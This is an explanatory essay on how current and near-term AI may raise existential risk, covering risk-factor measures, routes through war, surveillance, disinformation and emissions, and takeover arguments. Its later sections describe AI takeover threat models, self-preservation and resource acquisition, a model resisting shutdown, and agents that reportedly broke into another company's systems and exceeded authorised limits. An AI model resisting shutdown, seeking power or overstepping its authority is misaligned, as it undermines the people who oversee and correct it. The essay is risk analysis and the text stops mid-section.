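# Current and near-term AI as an existential risk factor

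## What an existential risk factor is

An existential risk factor is a condition or event that makes an existential catastrophe more likely but need not be the catastrophe itself. The term comes from the study of threats to humanity's entire future, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI) that its makers cannot control. Much of the field's work on AI has dealt with machines at least as capable as people. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) considered the AI that people already use and hypothesized that it can make other catastrophes more likely, for instance by feeding an arms race between powerful states. Testing this hypothesis requires precise terms, because a terrible event is not necessarily an existential catastrophe, and a factor can make such a catastrophe more likely without being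 its main cause.

### Existential and global catastrophes

Academic discussion of existential risk took off with a 2002 article by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Toby Ord, another philosopher, shortened this in *The Precipice* (2020) to a risk that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, also titled *The Precipice*, he explained that by potential he means the value of the best futures people could still realistically reach. An existential catastrophe is the event that destroys this potential, and an existential risk is the risk of that event.

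Extinction is the most obvious existential catastrophe. Ord adds unrecoverable collapse, in which survivors can never rebuild civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia, such as a worldwide totalitarian regime that nobody can ever overthrow. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives reasons for a definition this broad. A nuclear war or pandemic might leave a small population living at subsistence level forever. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can feed without making extinction more likely. Either loss would be comparable to extinction, so Greaves counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it is at least nearly as bad as premature extinction. She concedes that this works only for those who think premature extinction is enormously bad, which some ethical theories do not clearly imply.

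All these definitions depend on permanence, which is hard to judge at the time. Suppose a dictatorship took over the world with the help of AI. People living a year later could not know whether it would last forever or fall within a generation, so if "existential catastrophe" means value actually lost, they could not know whether one had happened. Greaves prefers to judge by expected value, which is how much value one should expect the future to have given the evidence at the time. She suggests that Ord's "potential", properly understood, means the same thing.

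A global catastrophe is a disaster of worldwide scale from which humanity could still recover. Ord mentions a proposed threshold of at least 10% of everyone alive dying in a single disaster. The Black Death may have crossed it, killing between a quarter and a half of Europe's people and perhaps one in ten people worldwide, but European civilisation did not collapse. The influenza of 1918 killed a few per cent of the world's population. There are therefore precedents, or near precedents, for global catastrophe, but none for existential catastrophe. Evidence that AI could help to bring about a disaster on the scale of the Black Death would be alarming, but it would not by itself show that AI adds to existential risk, because humanity might recover from such a disaster.

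### Ord's measure of a factor's contribution

Researchers usually sort existential risks by source, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI. Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that, while writing his book, he came to see that some conditions cut across these categories. He defines a risk factor, in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's paraphrase, as a situation, state of affairs or event that can increase the probability of an existential catastrophe or reduce humanity's ability to respond to one. The clause about response is strictly redundant, since a worse response also raises the probability that a disaster ends in existential catastrophe, but it is a useful reminder to consider what happens after a disaster begins.

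The opposite of a risk factor is a security factor, which the EA Forum entry *Existential risk factor* defines as one that decreases the probability of an existential catastrophe. A laboratory network that detects new pathogens early would be a plausible example. Ord's term "existential security" instead refers to a lasting state of low total risk.

Something can be both a risk factor and a direct source of risk. Ord finds it hard to imagine climate change destroying humanity by itself, though he would not be more than about 99% sure that humanity would survive very severe warming. He thinks climate change matters more as a risk factor, because a century of disputes over who must do what about it would leave countries less prepared for everything else. His other example in the conversation with Fitch involves AI. If machines displaced intellectual as well as physical labour, mass unemployment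 might push distressed nations towards radical policies and new ideologies, leaving them less able to deal with particular existential risks.

To say how much a factor matters, Ord uses a comparison familiar from public health. Statisticians can sort deaths by disease, so that each death falls under cancer, heart disease or some other heading. They can also ask how many deaths would disappear if nobody smoked, a question that runs across the headings. For existential risk the equivalent question is how far the total would fall if the factor went from its present level to its minimum. Write X for an existential catastrophe within some period, such as the next hundred years, and f for the level of the factor:

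$$\text{contribution of } f = \Pr(X \mid f = f_{\text{present}}) - \Pr(X \mid f = f_{\text{min}})$$

A risk factor's contribution can be measured in percentage points of existential risk, the same unit used for an asteroid or a pandemic. Ord puts the total risk over the next century at about one in six. He told Fitch that perhaps a tenth of that risk would disappear if war between great powers could be ruled out. On these figures, the total would fall from about 16.7% to 15%, so great-power war contributes roughly 1.7 percentage points.

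The formula should be read causally, as comparing the world as it is with a world in which something has changed the factor. Learning something new about the danger is not such a change. Ord's talk *The Precipice Revisited*, which updates the book to about early 2024, has a climate example that shows the difference. Countries responded to the threat of warming by emitting less carbon than they otherwise would have, which lowered the danger. Meanwhile, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Extreme outcomes became less probable on the evidence, but the planet was no safer. A factor's contribution concerns changes like the lower emissions.

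Contributions also overlap. If a catastrophe requires both a war and a new weapon, removing either would prevent it, so the formula attributes the full risk of that catastrophe to each. The contributions of several factors can therefore add up to more than the total risk, and a large figure for war does not by itself rule out a large figure for AI.

Choosing the minimum is harder for some factors than for others. For great-power war it is simply no such war, but for AI it could be either a world without AI or one that governs it better. The choice could even determine whether AI is found to raise or lower existential risk, since AI may also act as a security factor, for example by helping doctors recognise a new disease. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen acknowledge such benefits but do not try to estimate the net effect.

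The probabilities come from Ord's judgement, informed by research and by experts. *A critique of The Precipice*, which four readers wrote for an exercise in constructive criticism, praises the book's treatment of risk and security factors but doubts its numbers. Nobody has observed an existential catastrophe, so forecasters get no feedback, and the four critics know of no evidence that forecasting is useful more than about five years ahead. They could not agree whether unreliable numbers are better than none. Their objection seems right about the 1.7 points, which could easily be several times too high or too low. It is weaker against the formula itself, because we can have good reason to think that a factor raises the risk, and some idea of how, without knowing by how much.

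### How great-power war raises the risk

Great-power war, meaning war between any of the most powerful countries or blocs, is the standard example of a risk factor. It raises existential risk by several different routes, one of which does not require a war to occur.

Tension alone can change what governments build and what they can agree on. The United States made the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, but the two superpowers built their thousands of warheads, missile submarines and intercontinental missiles afterwards, while they feared a direct war that never happened. Mutual suspicion also makes it harder to agree on rules for new weapons or on a joint response to a pandemic. It is uncertain how much tension adds to existential risk, because frightened states also invest in defences, and a divided world may be less prone to make the same policy mistake everywhere at once.

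War could also be the catastrophe itself. The Second World War killed about 75 million people, some 3% of the world's population, so a war that ended humanity would have to kill more than thirty times as large a share. Ord writes that, with the arsenals that existed when he wrote the book, there was no known scientific pathway from all-out nuclear war to human extinction, and no solid account of how such a war could permanently end civilisation. He thinks the arsenals are likely to grow. The case for war as a direct existential catastrophe therefore depends largely on larger stockpiles or weapons not yet invented, and fear of war gives governments a reason to build them.

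A war could also combine with another danger. A pandemic might strike while hospitals, trade and governments have collapsed, or a victor might use surveillance technology to make its rule permanent, which would be a dystopia in Ord's sense. The period of added vulnerability to an unrelated disaster may be short, since the world's population recovered quickly after both world wars. The combination looks more dangerous when the war itself causes the second disaster, for example if one side releases an engineered pathogen.

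*Great power conflict*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a best guess of between 0.05% and 2%, a fortyfold range, for the probability that war will directly cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. Ord's estimate of 1.7 percentage points falls within that range, but it is meant to include war's indirect effects as well. The two estimates are also not independent, because Ord was an adviser to 80,000 Hours when his book appeared.

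The level of a risk factor can change faster than estimates of its contribution are updated. In the book, Ord called a war between great powers within the decade almost unthinkable. By his later talk, Russia had invaded Ukraine, and he judged that the invasion had brought nuclear powers substantially closer to nuclear war. This changes the factor's present level in the formula, so a contribution calculated for 2020 no longer holds.

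### Where AI could enter

AI can also add to risk by various routes, which researchers have classified in several ways. In 2019, AI governance researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe proposed separating structural risks from accidents and misuse. In an accident, a fault or oversight makes a system behave in a harmful way that nobody intended. Misuse is deliberate, as when someone asks a language model for help with a weapon. Structural risk arises when AI "shapes the broader environment in ways that could be disruptive or harmful", even though the system works as designed and its users mean no harm. For example, a state that fears a rival's AI could locate its missile submarines might keep its other missiles ready to launch at shorter notice. Structural risk is the hardest of the three to count because such a change involves no malfunction or culprit.

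*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2018) begins its analysis with the society that suffers the harm. A hazard is the source of direct harm, such as a virus. A vulnerability is a weakness in society that lets the hazard do more damage, and exposure is the extent to which people and systems lie in its path. The 1918 influenza reached almost every part of the globe because exposure was high, while the Black Death, in a less connected world, never reached some continents. Some vulnerabilities and exposures come from human nature or our place in space and time, others persist because people failed to act or acted badly, and people create a few on purpose. Under this framework, AI can contribute to existential risk without being a hazard. For example, software that leaves a country's citizens unable to agree on basic facts kills nobody directly, but it may be a serious vulnerability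 when a virus arrives.

In *Defence in depth against human extinction* (2020), Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg describe three layers of defence, each acting at a different stage of a disaster. Prevention stops a disaster from starting. Response keeps it from growing to a global scale. Resilience keeps a global disaster from ending in extinction, for example through food stocks that outlast a failed harvest. A disaster causes extinction only if all three layers fail, so the chance of extinction is the product of the chances of failure at each layer. A factor that makes any one layer more likely to fail therefore raises the chance of extinction in the same proportion.

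The vocabularies are compatible, and describing a case often takes more than one. A terrorist using a language model to help make a pathogen is misuse that weakens prevention. If false claims written by AI then persuade people to refuse a vaccine, the harm occurs through a vulnerability and weakens the response. This may be misuse or structural risk, depending on whether anyone spread the claims on purpose.

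### What "current and near-term AI" means

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen take their terms from the risk researcher Seth Baum. Near-term AI already exists, or developers are actively working on it "with a clear path to being built and deployed". Long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence, and mid-term AI falls between the two, with some overlap at the edges. Current AI is the part of near-term AI that already exists. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also treat a system as inseparable from its surroundings, so a recommendation algorithm includes the company that runs it and the political setting in which people use it.

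The systems that count as current and near-term AI have changed a lot since 2022. When Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen published their paper, in the summer before ChatGPT's release, they were considering systems such as the recommender systems that choose what people see on social media, facial and voice recognition, predictive policing, and software said to read emotions from faces. By about early 2024, as Ord describes it, the most advanced systems were language models that generate text and images. He noted that these were not inherently agents, meaning systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions, but it seemed to him that people would be able to build powerful agents out of them. As of October 2026, companies offer such agents, which use other software, write and run code, and work on a task for hours with little supervision. The older systems remain in use, as do specialised scientific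 tools such as AlphaFold, with which Google DeepMind found the structures of 200 million proteins. All of these now count as near-term AI, and findings about one do not necessarily apply to another. For example, evidence from 2022 about recommender systems may still be relevant to how people form political opinions today, but it can hardly establish what an agent could do for someone planning an attack.

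## The case that today's AI amplifies other dangers

People who hold this view start with dangers that already exist, such as nuclear arsenals and lethal viruses, and point out that our safety from them depends on how people behave. Rival governments have to avoid war, legislatures have to act on slow-moving threats, and the public has to follow good advice in a pandemic. If AI makes people worse at any of this, existential risk rises, even if no current AI system could end the world by itself and AI never becomes more capable than it is now.

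The argument is strongest when AI affects many dangers at once. Ord estimates a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe in the next century. He puts the chance from AI with the wrong goals at one in ten, which leaves roughly one in fifteen for everything else. If AI's effects on politics made all the other catastrophes a tenth more likely, the total would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, or two-fifths of the risk Ord attributes to great-power war. The tenth is only an illustration, since nobody has measured such an increase, but a fairly mild effect could matter a great deal if it were broad enough.

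### Seven routes to catastrophe

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen begin with two broad changes. AI shifts power among states, technology companies and citizens, and it alters what information people receive and whether they can trust it. Their graph has arrows from near-term AI, through these changes, to the known sources of existential risk. Some arrows lead instead to general risk factors, which hamper the response to any danger. The graph has seven main kinds of route.

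| Route | Starts from | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| AI arms race | Relations between states | Uncontrolled advanced AI; less money and attention for other dangers |
| Great-power war | Relations between states | Nuclear and biological risk |
| Malicious use | AI itself | Biological risk; disinformation on social media |
| Carbon emissions | AI itself | Environmental risk |
| Surveillance | Relations between states and citizens | Lasting repressive regimes |
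| Lobbying and regulation | Relations between states and companies | Worse political decisions |
| Collective behaviour | Social media | Worse political decisions; biological and environmental risk |

An AI arms race could start even if both sides are wrong about each other. China published a national plan for AI in 2017, and in 2021 an American government commission warned that the country's technological dominance was under threat. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think that such fears could be enough to start a race, which would give developers a reason to cut corners on safety and governments a reason to neglect other problems. They compare the second effect to the COVID-19 pandemic, when some writers warned that the emergency was distracting governments from climate change and nuclear proliferation. Governments do have limited attention, but an AI race might take up much less of it than the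 pandemic did.

If the rivalry became military, a nuclear first strike would become more likely. Rivalry could also tempt states to develop biological weapons, and international defences against these are weak. Ord noted that the Biological Weapons Convention had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. The step from an AI race to a war is the doubtful one. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call it conceivable but do not estimate its likelihood.

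Malicious use needs no such step, because someone could use AI to help design a pathogen. The paper acknowledged that this was speculative in 2022, when the main evidence was that AI had become very good at predicting protein shapes. The other malicious use in the graph is targeted disinformation, which joins the longest of the seven routes.

That route starts with advertising, because social media companies earn more when people stay longer. They therefore train recommender systems to hold attention, and posts that make people angry do this well. On this account, users see more and more of what they already believe and become easier to mislead. Convincing fake videos make this worse because people may believe them and may also dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Polarised voters then elect representatives who refuse to compromise, and a distrustful public ignores advice on quarantine or vaccination.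 For this to add to existential risk, AI must have made people more divided than they would otherwise be, the division must change what they do in an emergency, and that change must matter in a disaster large enough to threaten humanity's future. The COVID-19 pandemic, the paper's main example, is relevant to the second condition but hardly to the third.

Australia provides a more concrete example of the lobbying route. In February 2021 its government proposed to make platforms pay for the news they distribute. Facebook responded by restricting Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. The episode shows that technology companies can put pressure on a state. But the two sides reached an agreement, and the companies' power came from their size and reach, to which AI was only one contributor.

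Surveillance has the most direct path to existential catastrophe. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found in 2019 that AI surveillance was spreading faster than experts commonly understood, in countries ranging from closed autocracies to advanced democracies. In the United States, more than 2,000 police and fire departments had partnerships with Ring, Amazon's video doorbell company. Such tools could make it easier for a government to suppress opposition indefinitely. If a regime that did so became worldwide and permanent, it would itself be an existential catastrophe.

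The paper also lists asteroids and supervolcanoes as sources of risk. AI does not make either more likely, so it could raise these risks only by leaving people less able to respond.

### The carbon route

Carbon emissions are the easiest of the seven routes to quantify. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen report that training a single language model emits 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, as much as 125 return flights between New York and Beijing. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) describes a training run that emits about as much as one flight across America. Both cite a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and colleagues, but the larger figure covers an automated search through many possible designs, each of which takes computing power to test. Even the larger figure is less than a hundred-millionth of the roughly 38 billion tonnes of carbon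 dioxide that the world emits from fossil fuels each year.

The scale has changed since then. Schön and colleagues cite a McKinsey projection that the power demand of the world's data centres will grow from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 gigawatts in 2030, with AI taking up around 70% of capacity. Google's emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, although the company had become more efficient and bought more renewable energy. Microsoft has reported a 29% rise in emissions since 2020, largely because of new infrastructure for AI.

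The effect on the climate can be estimated roughly from the top of McKinsey's range. If AI's share, about 153 gigawatts, ran at full power all year, it would use about 1,340 terawatt-hours, between 4% and 5% of the electricity the world generates now. At about half a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, close to today's world average, it would emit about 670 million tonnes a year, just under 2% of the fossil-fuel total. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's central estimate is that each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C, so thirty years at this rate would add roughly a hundredth of a degree.

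The result could be too high, because data centres do not run at full power all the time and grids may become cleaner. It could also be too low, because companies may power new sites with gas or coal, demand may keep growing after 2030, and the calculation leaves out emissions from making chips and buildings. AI's emissions would have to be about ten times larger to add even a tenth of a degree, and Ord finds it hard to see how even several degrees of warming could destroy humanity by itself.

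AI might also reduce emissions elsewhere. Schön and colleagues list the International Energy Agency, several academic papers and most of the large technology companies among those who promote it as a tool against climate change. On the figures above, AI would offset its own emissions if it cut the rest of the world's by about 2%. That does not seem a demanding target for a technology that can help run power grids and factories. But savings are hard to verify because they depend on a guess about what would have happened without AI. Some also disappear through rebound effects, as when a more efficient process becomes cheaper and people use it more. AI also helps oil and gas companies find and extract fuel that might otherwise have stayed in the ground.

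Schön and colleagues focus on such indirect effects in an expert assessment written for a project funded by the German research ministry. They define systemic environmental risks as harms that arise mostly because AI becomes part of economic, social and physical infrastructure, and only secondarily from the resources it consumes. Their framework has three levels: structural conditions, such as the concentration of power in a few companies, enable mechanisms that produce the damage. These mechanisms include rebound and path dependence, in which early choices are hard to reverse. For example, a gas plant built for a data centre may run for decades. The assessment gives good reasons to look beyond electricity bills, but it does not estimate how large the indirect effects are. It draws on a literature review, for which one author selected the sources, and on six interviews, two for each of three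 case studies (farming, oil and gas, and waste). Schön and colleagues present the interviews as illustrations.

AI's emissions are growing, but their effect on existential risk is probably tiny. AI's indirect effects could be larger, or could even lower emissions overall.

### What the number of arrows can tell us

The graph uses the same arrow for the carbon route as for every other route. This is a problem for the ranking that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively draw from it, in which an effect of AI probably matters more if it works through several routes or affects several sources of risk. Relations between states rank as particularly important because they affect five of the six sources. Surveillance seems less concerning because it affects only one, the risk of a lasting repressive regime. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call such conclusions "speculative at best", since they depend on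 how strong each link is and how large each risk was to begin with.

The count is also questionable. Relations between states have direct arrows to only three sources of risk, namely nuclear weapons, biology and uncontrolled advanced AI. The count apparently reaches five only by including the diversion of money and attention, which would also weaken the response to climate change and natural disasters. But social media and corporate lobbying both lead to worse political decisions, which the paper also treats as a general risk factor. If such indirect effects count, social media and lobbying should affect at least as many sources as relations between states do.

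A factor that affects more risks does not necessarily add more risk overall. If worse relations between states added 0.01 percentage points to each of five risks, and surveillance added 0.1 points to one, surveillance would matter twice as much. Surveillance could also lead to existential catastrophe in fewer steps. An arms race would have to lead to a war, and the war to something humanity cannot recover from, whereas a permanent worldwide dictatorship would itself be the catastrophe. Relations between states may still deserve first place, but the reason would have to be how dangerous great-power war is and how much AI affects that danger.

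Another limitation is that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, given their paper's purpose, leave out AI's benefits, so every arrow in the graph represents an increase in danger. AI that helps defenders notice a cyber-attack or helps plan the response to a volcanic eruption would need an arrow representing a decrease. The graph can therefore show ways in which AI raises existential risk, but not whether AI raises it overall.

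The graph seems to be missing an arrow, because it shows cybersecurity affecting existential risk only by worsening relations between states, though the paper discusses cybersecurity at some length. One danger it covers is that AI used for defence creates new weaknesses. In one experiment it cites, adding 8% faulty data to the training set of a system that recommends drug doses changed the doses for half the patients by more than 75%. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) treats AI-run cyber-attacks as a catastrophic danger in their own right, one that researchers in both AI safety and military ethics have underestimated.

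Harm of this kind has some precedent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes the NotPetya malware of 2017. It spread automatically from one system to the next and caused widespread disruption far beyond its original target, and no diplomatic crisis had to come first. NotPetya was nowhere near a global catastrophe, and the scale of catastrophe in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* starts at events like the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, so a "catastrophic" cyber-attack might still be very far from an existential one. The greater danger may be an attack that shuts down hospitals or power grids while a country is dealing with another crisis. If so, the graph needs an arrow from cybersecurity to the general capacity to respond.

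### Military AI

Several researchers have looked more closely at war, where the graph has its most important arrows. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023, first released in 2022) examine whether military AI could help cause an event that kills at least a million people across several regions within a few years. They consider two candidates, swarms of autonomous weapons and the use of AI in connection with nuclear weapons.

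Maas and colleagues find the swarms worrying but unlikely to cause a disaster on that scale in the near term. In the 2022 version, they argue that production limits and high costs make such weapons uncompetitive with the weapons of mass destruction states already have. This judgement depends on prices, so it could become outdated even without progress in AI. They consider the combination of AI and nuclear weapons much more dangerous, and outline six hypothetical scenarios in which AI used in, around or against nuclear forces makes escalation more likely.

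This result favours the amplifier view, because the scenario in which AI makes an older weapon more likely to be used comes out as more dangerous than the one in which AI itself does the killing. However, a threshold of a million deaths is low for assessing existential risk. The 10% threshold for a global catastrophe would now mean about 800 million deaths, and even that might not be existential. Maas and colleagues also warn against assuming that armies will adopt AI quickly. When they wrote, most military uses were at an early stage, and they expected the majority to be in areas such as logistics and training.

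Three years later, Garcia (2026) wrote in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, a Global Challenges Foundation report, that several countries were already using AI on the battlefield to analyse intelligence and recommend actions to commanders. She worries most about speed. An army that decides faster has an advantage, so its rivals adopt similar systems, and in a crisis everyone has less time to notice a mistake. States also hide what their systems can do, which adds to the danger because their rivals assume the worst. In November 2024, 165 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on military AI and two against, but there are still no universal rules.

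Garcia explains how military AI could cause a war that nobody wanted, while the 2022 graph shows only an arrow. Her chapter is a brief overview for policymakers, though, and does not measure how often any of this happens. Some of its claims go further than its evidence, such as that human judgement is becoming "increasingly peripheral to conflict dynamics". Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* is more cautious. The organisation, which advises donors, says military AI could increase the risk factors for great-power war and nuclear instability, and calls the subject under-studied.

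### Several effects at once

Most of these arguments follow one route at a time. The Federation of American Scientists instead ask what happens when AI acts at several points together, using a formula familiar in national security:

$$\text{risk} = \text{threat} \times \text{vulnerability} \times \text{consequence}$$

Threat covers the people who might do harm, what they want and what they can do. Vulnerability is the weakness that lets them succeed, and consequence is the damage that follows. In the report's example, polio vaccination left far fewer people susceptible and made the virus much rarer, so the risk fell sharply even though the virus still exists. AI could increase all three by giving attackers better tools, making important systems harder to understand, and leaving less time to contain a failure.

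Because the terms multiply, modest changes in each can produce a large change in the risk. If AI raised each term by 20%, the risk would rise by 73%, since 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 is about 1.73. This is perhaps the best reason to take the amplifier view seriously, even if no single effect of AI looks alarming. But AI's benefits multiply too, so if AI lowered each term by 20%, the risk would fall by almost half. The report also describes the formula as only a rule of thumb. The three terms are not independent, because attackers adapt to defences and a disaster can change what people attempt next. The true increase could therefore be higher or lower than 73%, even if AI did raise each term by 20%.

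*Converging Risks* distinguishes three views of where AI is heading. Some people think it is mostly hype, others see it as a powerful but normal technology comparable to electricity, and a third group expects autonomous systems that may escape human control. The argument that AI amplifies other dangers holds even if the second view is right, because harm can come from a useful technology spreading through fallible institutions. In a separate post about the project, the Federation of American Scientists says AI changes the "speed, scale, complexity, and interaction of risks that already exist".

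The project lasted 18 months, and more than 300 people attended its workshops. Such workshops are a good way to learn what specialists in nuclear weapons, biology and cybersecurity fear, but they do not produce an estimate of how much AI adds to existential risk. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from AI, funded the project, although the report states that the views in it are the authors' own.

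The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a better-known group of experts, has reached a similar position. Each year it sets the Doomsday Clock to show how close its Science and Security Board thinks the world is to catastrophe. *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) announced the closest setting in the Clock's history. Its many reasons include the use of AI in the armed forces of the United States, Russia and China, and the possibility that AI will help someone design new pathogens. The board also thinks AI could spread so much false information that people can no longer have the fact-based discussions they need to deal with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. This is close to the collective-behaviour route of 2022. The accompanying *Disruptive technologies* (2026) says the distortion will "likely remain an important obstacle" to dealing with these threats.

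The board describes amplification most explicitly when discussing autocracy. It calls the spread of nationalistic autocracies a "threat accelerant" because it makes other dangers harder to reverse, though the board does not consider it an existential threat in itself. This is what Ord means by a risk factor, and much of what the board says about AI fits the same description. But the Clock's setting of 85 seconds to midnight reflects the board's overall judgement about the world, including the war in Ukraine, the end of nuclear arms control and the weakening of public health in the United States. The setting is not broken down by cause, so we cannot use it to work out how much of the danger comes from AI.

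## The case that AI itself is the main danger

Some researchers think AI itself is the main danger, regardless of how it affects the risks from nuclear weapons or viruses. An older version of this view holds that a very capable system could take control, perhaps quite suddenly. More recently, others have argued that ordinary harms from AI could add up until society breaks down, or until people lose their influence over society even without a breakdown.

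### The decisive pathway

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) uses the term "decisive" for the view that AI would cause an existential catastrophe through an abrupt, large-scale event. She treats Bostrom as its main representative, though Eliezer Yudkowsky had explored many of the same ideas earlier and less formally.

Bostrom's argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, and rests on two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a system would not acquire better goals just by becoming more intelligent. The instrumental convergence thesis is that systems with very different final goals have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help achieve nearly any final goal.

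Nick Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would make fewer if people switched it off, so it has a reason to get rid of them, and it could also turn their bodies into paperclips. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook gives another example of harm without malice, which they credit to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky. A system with the goal of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers.

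Kasirzadeh also explains why such a system might be hard to stop. Extra computing power makes it more capable, which helps it get even more, while people's chances of intervening shrink. Predators eventually run short of prey, but she sees no comparable limit on a superintelligence with access to factories and power grids.

The two theses make a takeover conceivable but don't establish how likely it is. A system with a harmful goal might be too weak to act on it, or people might notice in time. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that capable systems would not necessarily all seek power, even if it would be useful to them. They want separate evidence for each step: the initial failure, its spread, the failure to stop it, and the loss of any realistic way to recover. By this standard, an experiment in which a model resists being switched off supports only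 an early step.

### Why holders of this view rank amplification second

Ord thinks the most plausible existential risk from AI is that an AI system seizes control of the future. He puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, and about 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change (*Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, EA Forum, 2020). Someone who agrees with him might therefore worry less about AI's effects on other dangers.

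If AI doubled the existential risk from nuclear war, it would add 0.1 percentage points to the total on Ord's figures. Reducing the risk from unaligned AI from 10% to 9.9% would cancel that out. To add as much risk as Ord attributes to unaligned AI, AI would have to make all the other existential risks combined two and a half times as large.

Ord says each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if his figure for AI were three times too high and his figure for nuclear war three times too low, AI would still be about eleven times as dangerous. But MichaelA, who wrote the post, is surprised that Ord is so confident, and thinks the estimates could be off by orders of magnitude. The comparison is much closer for engineered pandemics, which Ord puts at 1 in 30. If AI doubled that risk, it would add 3.3 percentage points, a third of his figure for unaligned AI.

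There is also a problem with what the 1 in 10 includes. MichaelA lists five kinds of catastrophe it might cover:

- a system that does not even try to do what its operators want
- a system that tries, but makes a catastrophic mistake
- a system that faithfully serves a malicious operator
- a system that serves what people believe they value, when on reflection they would want something else
- a system that pursues no goals of its own but destabilises its surroundings, for instance by upsetting nuclear strategy.

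Ord writes mostly about the first, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and a "slow slide into an AI-controlled future". According to the post, it is unclear whether his 1 in 10 estimate includes these. If the estimate includes the risk of AI destabilising nuclear strategy, part of it comes from AI amplifying other dangers, and the comparison wrongly counts that part as direct risk from AI.

Ranking amplification second is reasonable for someone who already believes that the chance of a takeover this century is at least several per cent. Ord's number is a statement of that belief, so it gives doubters little reason to change their minds.

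### The AI race as a reason to skimp on safety

Today's AI can be a risk factor even for a takeover by a later system, most obviously through competition between developers. A developer that spends an extra three months testing a model may lose customers, investors and staff to one that does not. Developers also tend to trust themselves more than their rivals, so each can conclude that the world would be safer if it stayed ahead, even if it has to skip some precautions. Together they may then go faster than any of them would have chosen alone. The commercial success of current systems makes this worse by raising the reward for being first.

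*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, calls race dynamics a "risk amplifier", along with accidents, corporate indifference and coordination failures. It also cites a safety index that the Future of Life Institute published in summer 2025, which graded seven companies on their readiness for existential risks. Anthropic did best, with a D. The institute is a campaigning organisation, and a company could earn a D for reasons unrelated to its rivals, but the grades do suggest that the companies could have been much better prepared.

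Sienicki and Sienicki have a formula that is useful for thinking about the race:

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

Here $C_{\text{AI}}$ is the capacity of AI systems to do things with serious consequences, and $C_{\text{control}}$ is the capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt those systems. A race can widen the gap $G$ by speeding up the development of new capabilities and leaving less time to learn how to control them. But there is no agreed way to measure either quantity, and a widening gap could still be safe if control had a large enough margin to begin with.

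The events of 2026 give evidence on both sides. In February, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, dropped its public pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is almost exactly what we would expect if the race argument is correct.

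Later in the year, companies did stop some work. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems in July. OpenAI then dropped its planned October release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, as Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

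So companies can sometimes pause despite competition, even when a delay is expensive. But OpenAI acted after seeing something go wrong, and Bostrom's argument is most worrying when nothing visibly goes wrong until the system is too powerful to stop. Anthropic committed to only the first of Amodei's three steps, the one a company can take alone, and the other two need rivals to agree. The race therefore remains a plausible risk factor for a takeover, though nobody knows how much it adds to the risk.

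### How ordinary harms could accumulate

In the same 2025 *Philosophical Studies* article, Kasirzadeh proposes an alternative to the decisive view. Her accumulative hypothesis is that AI could cause a series of smaller disruptions, "gradually weakening systemic resilience until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". She compares this to climate change, where emissions that matter little individually can together do lasting damage.

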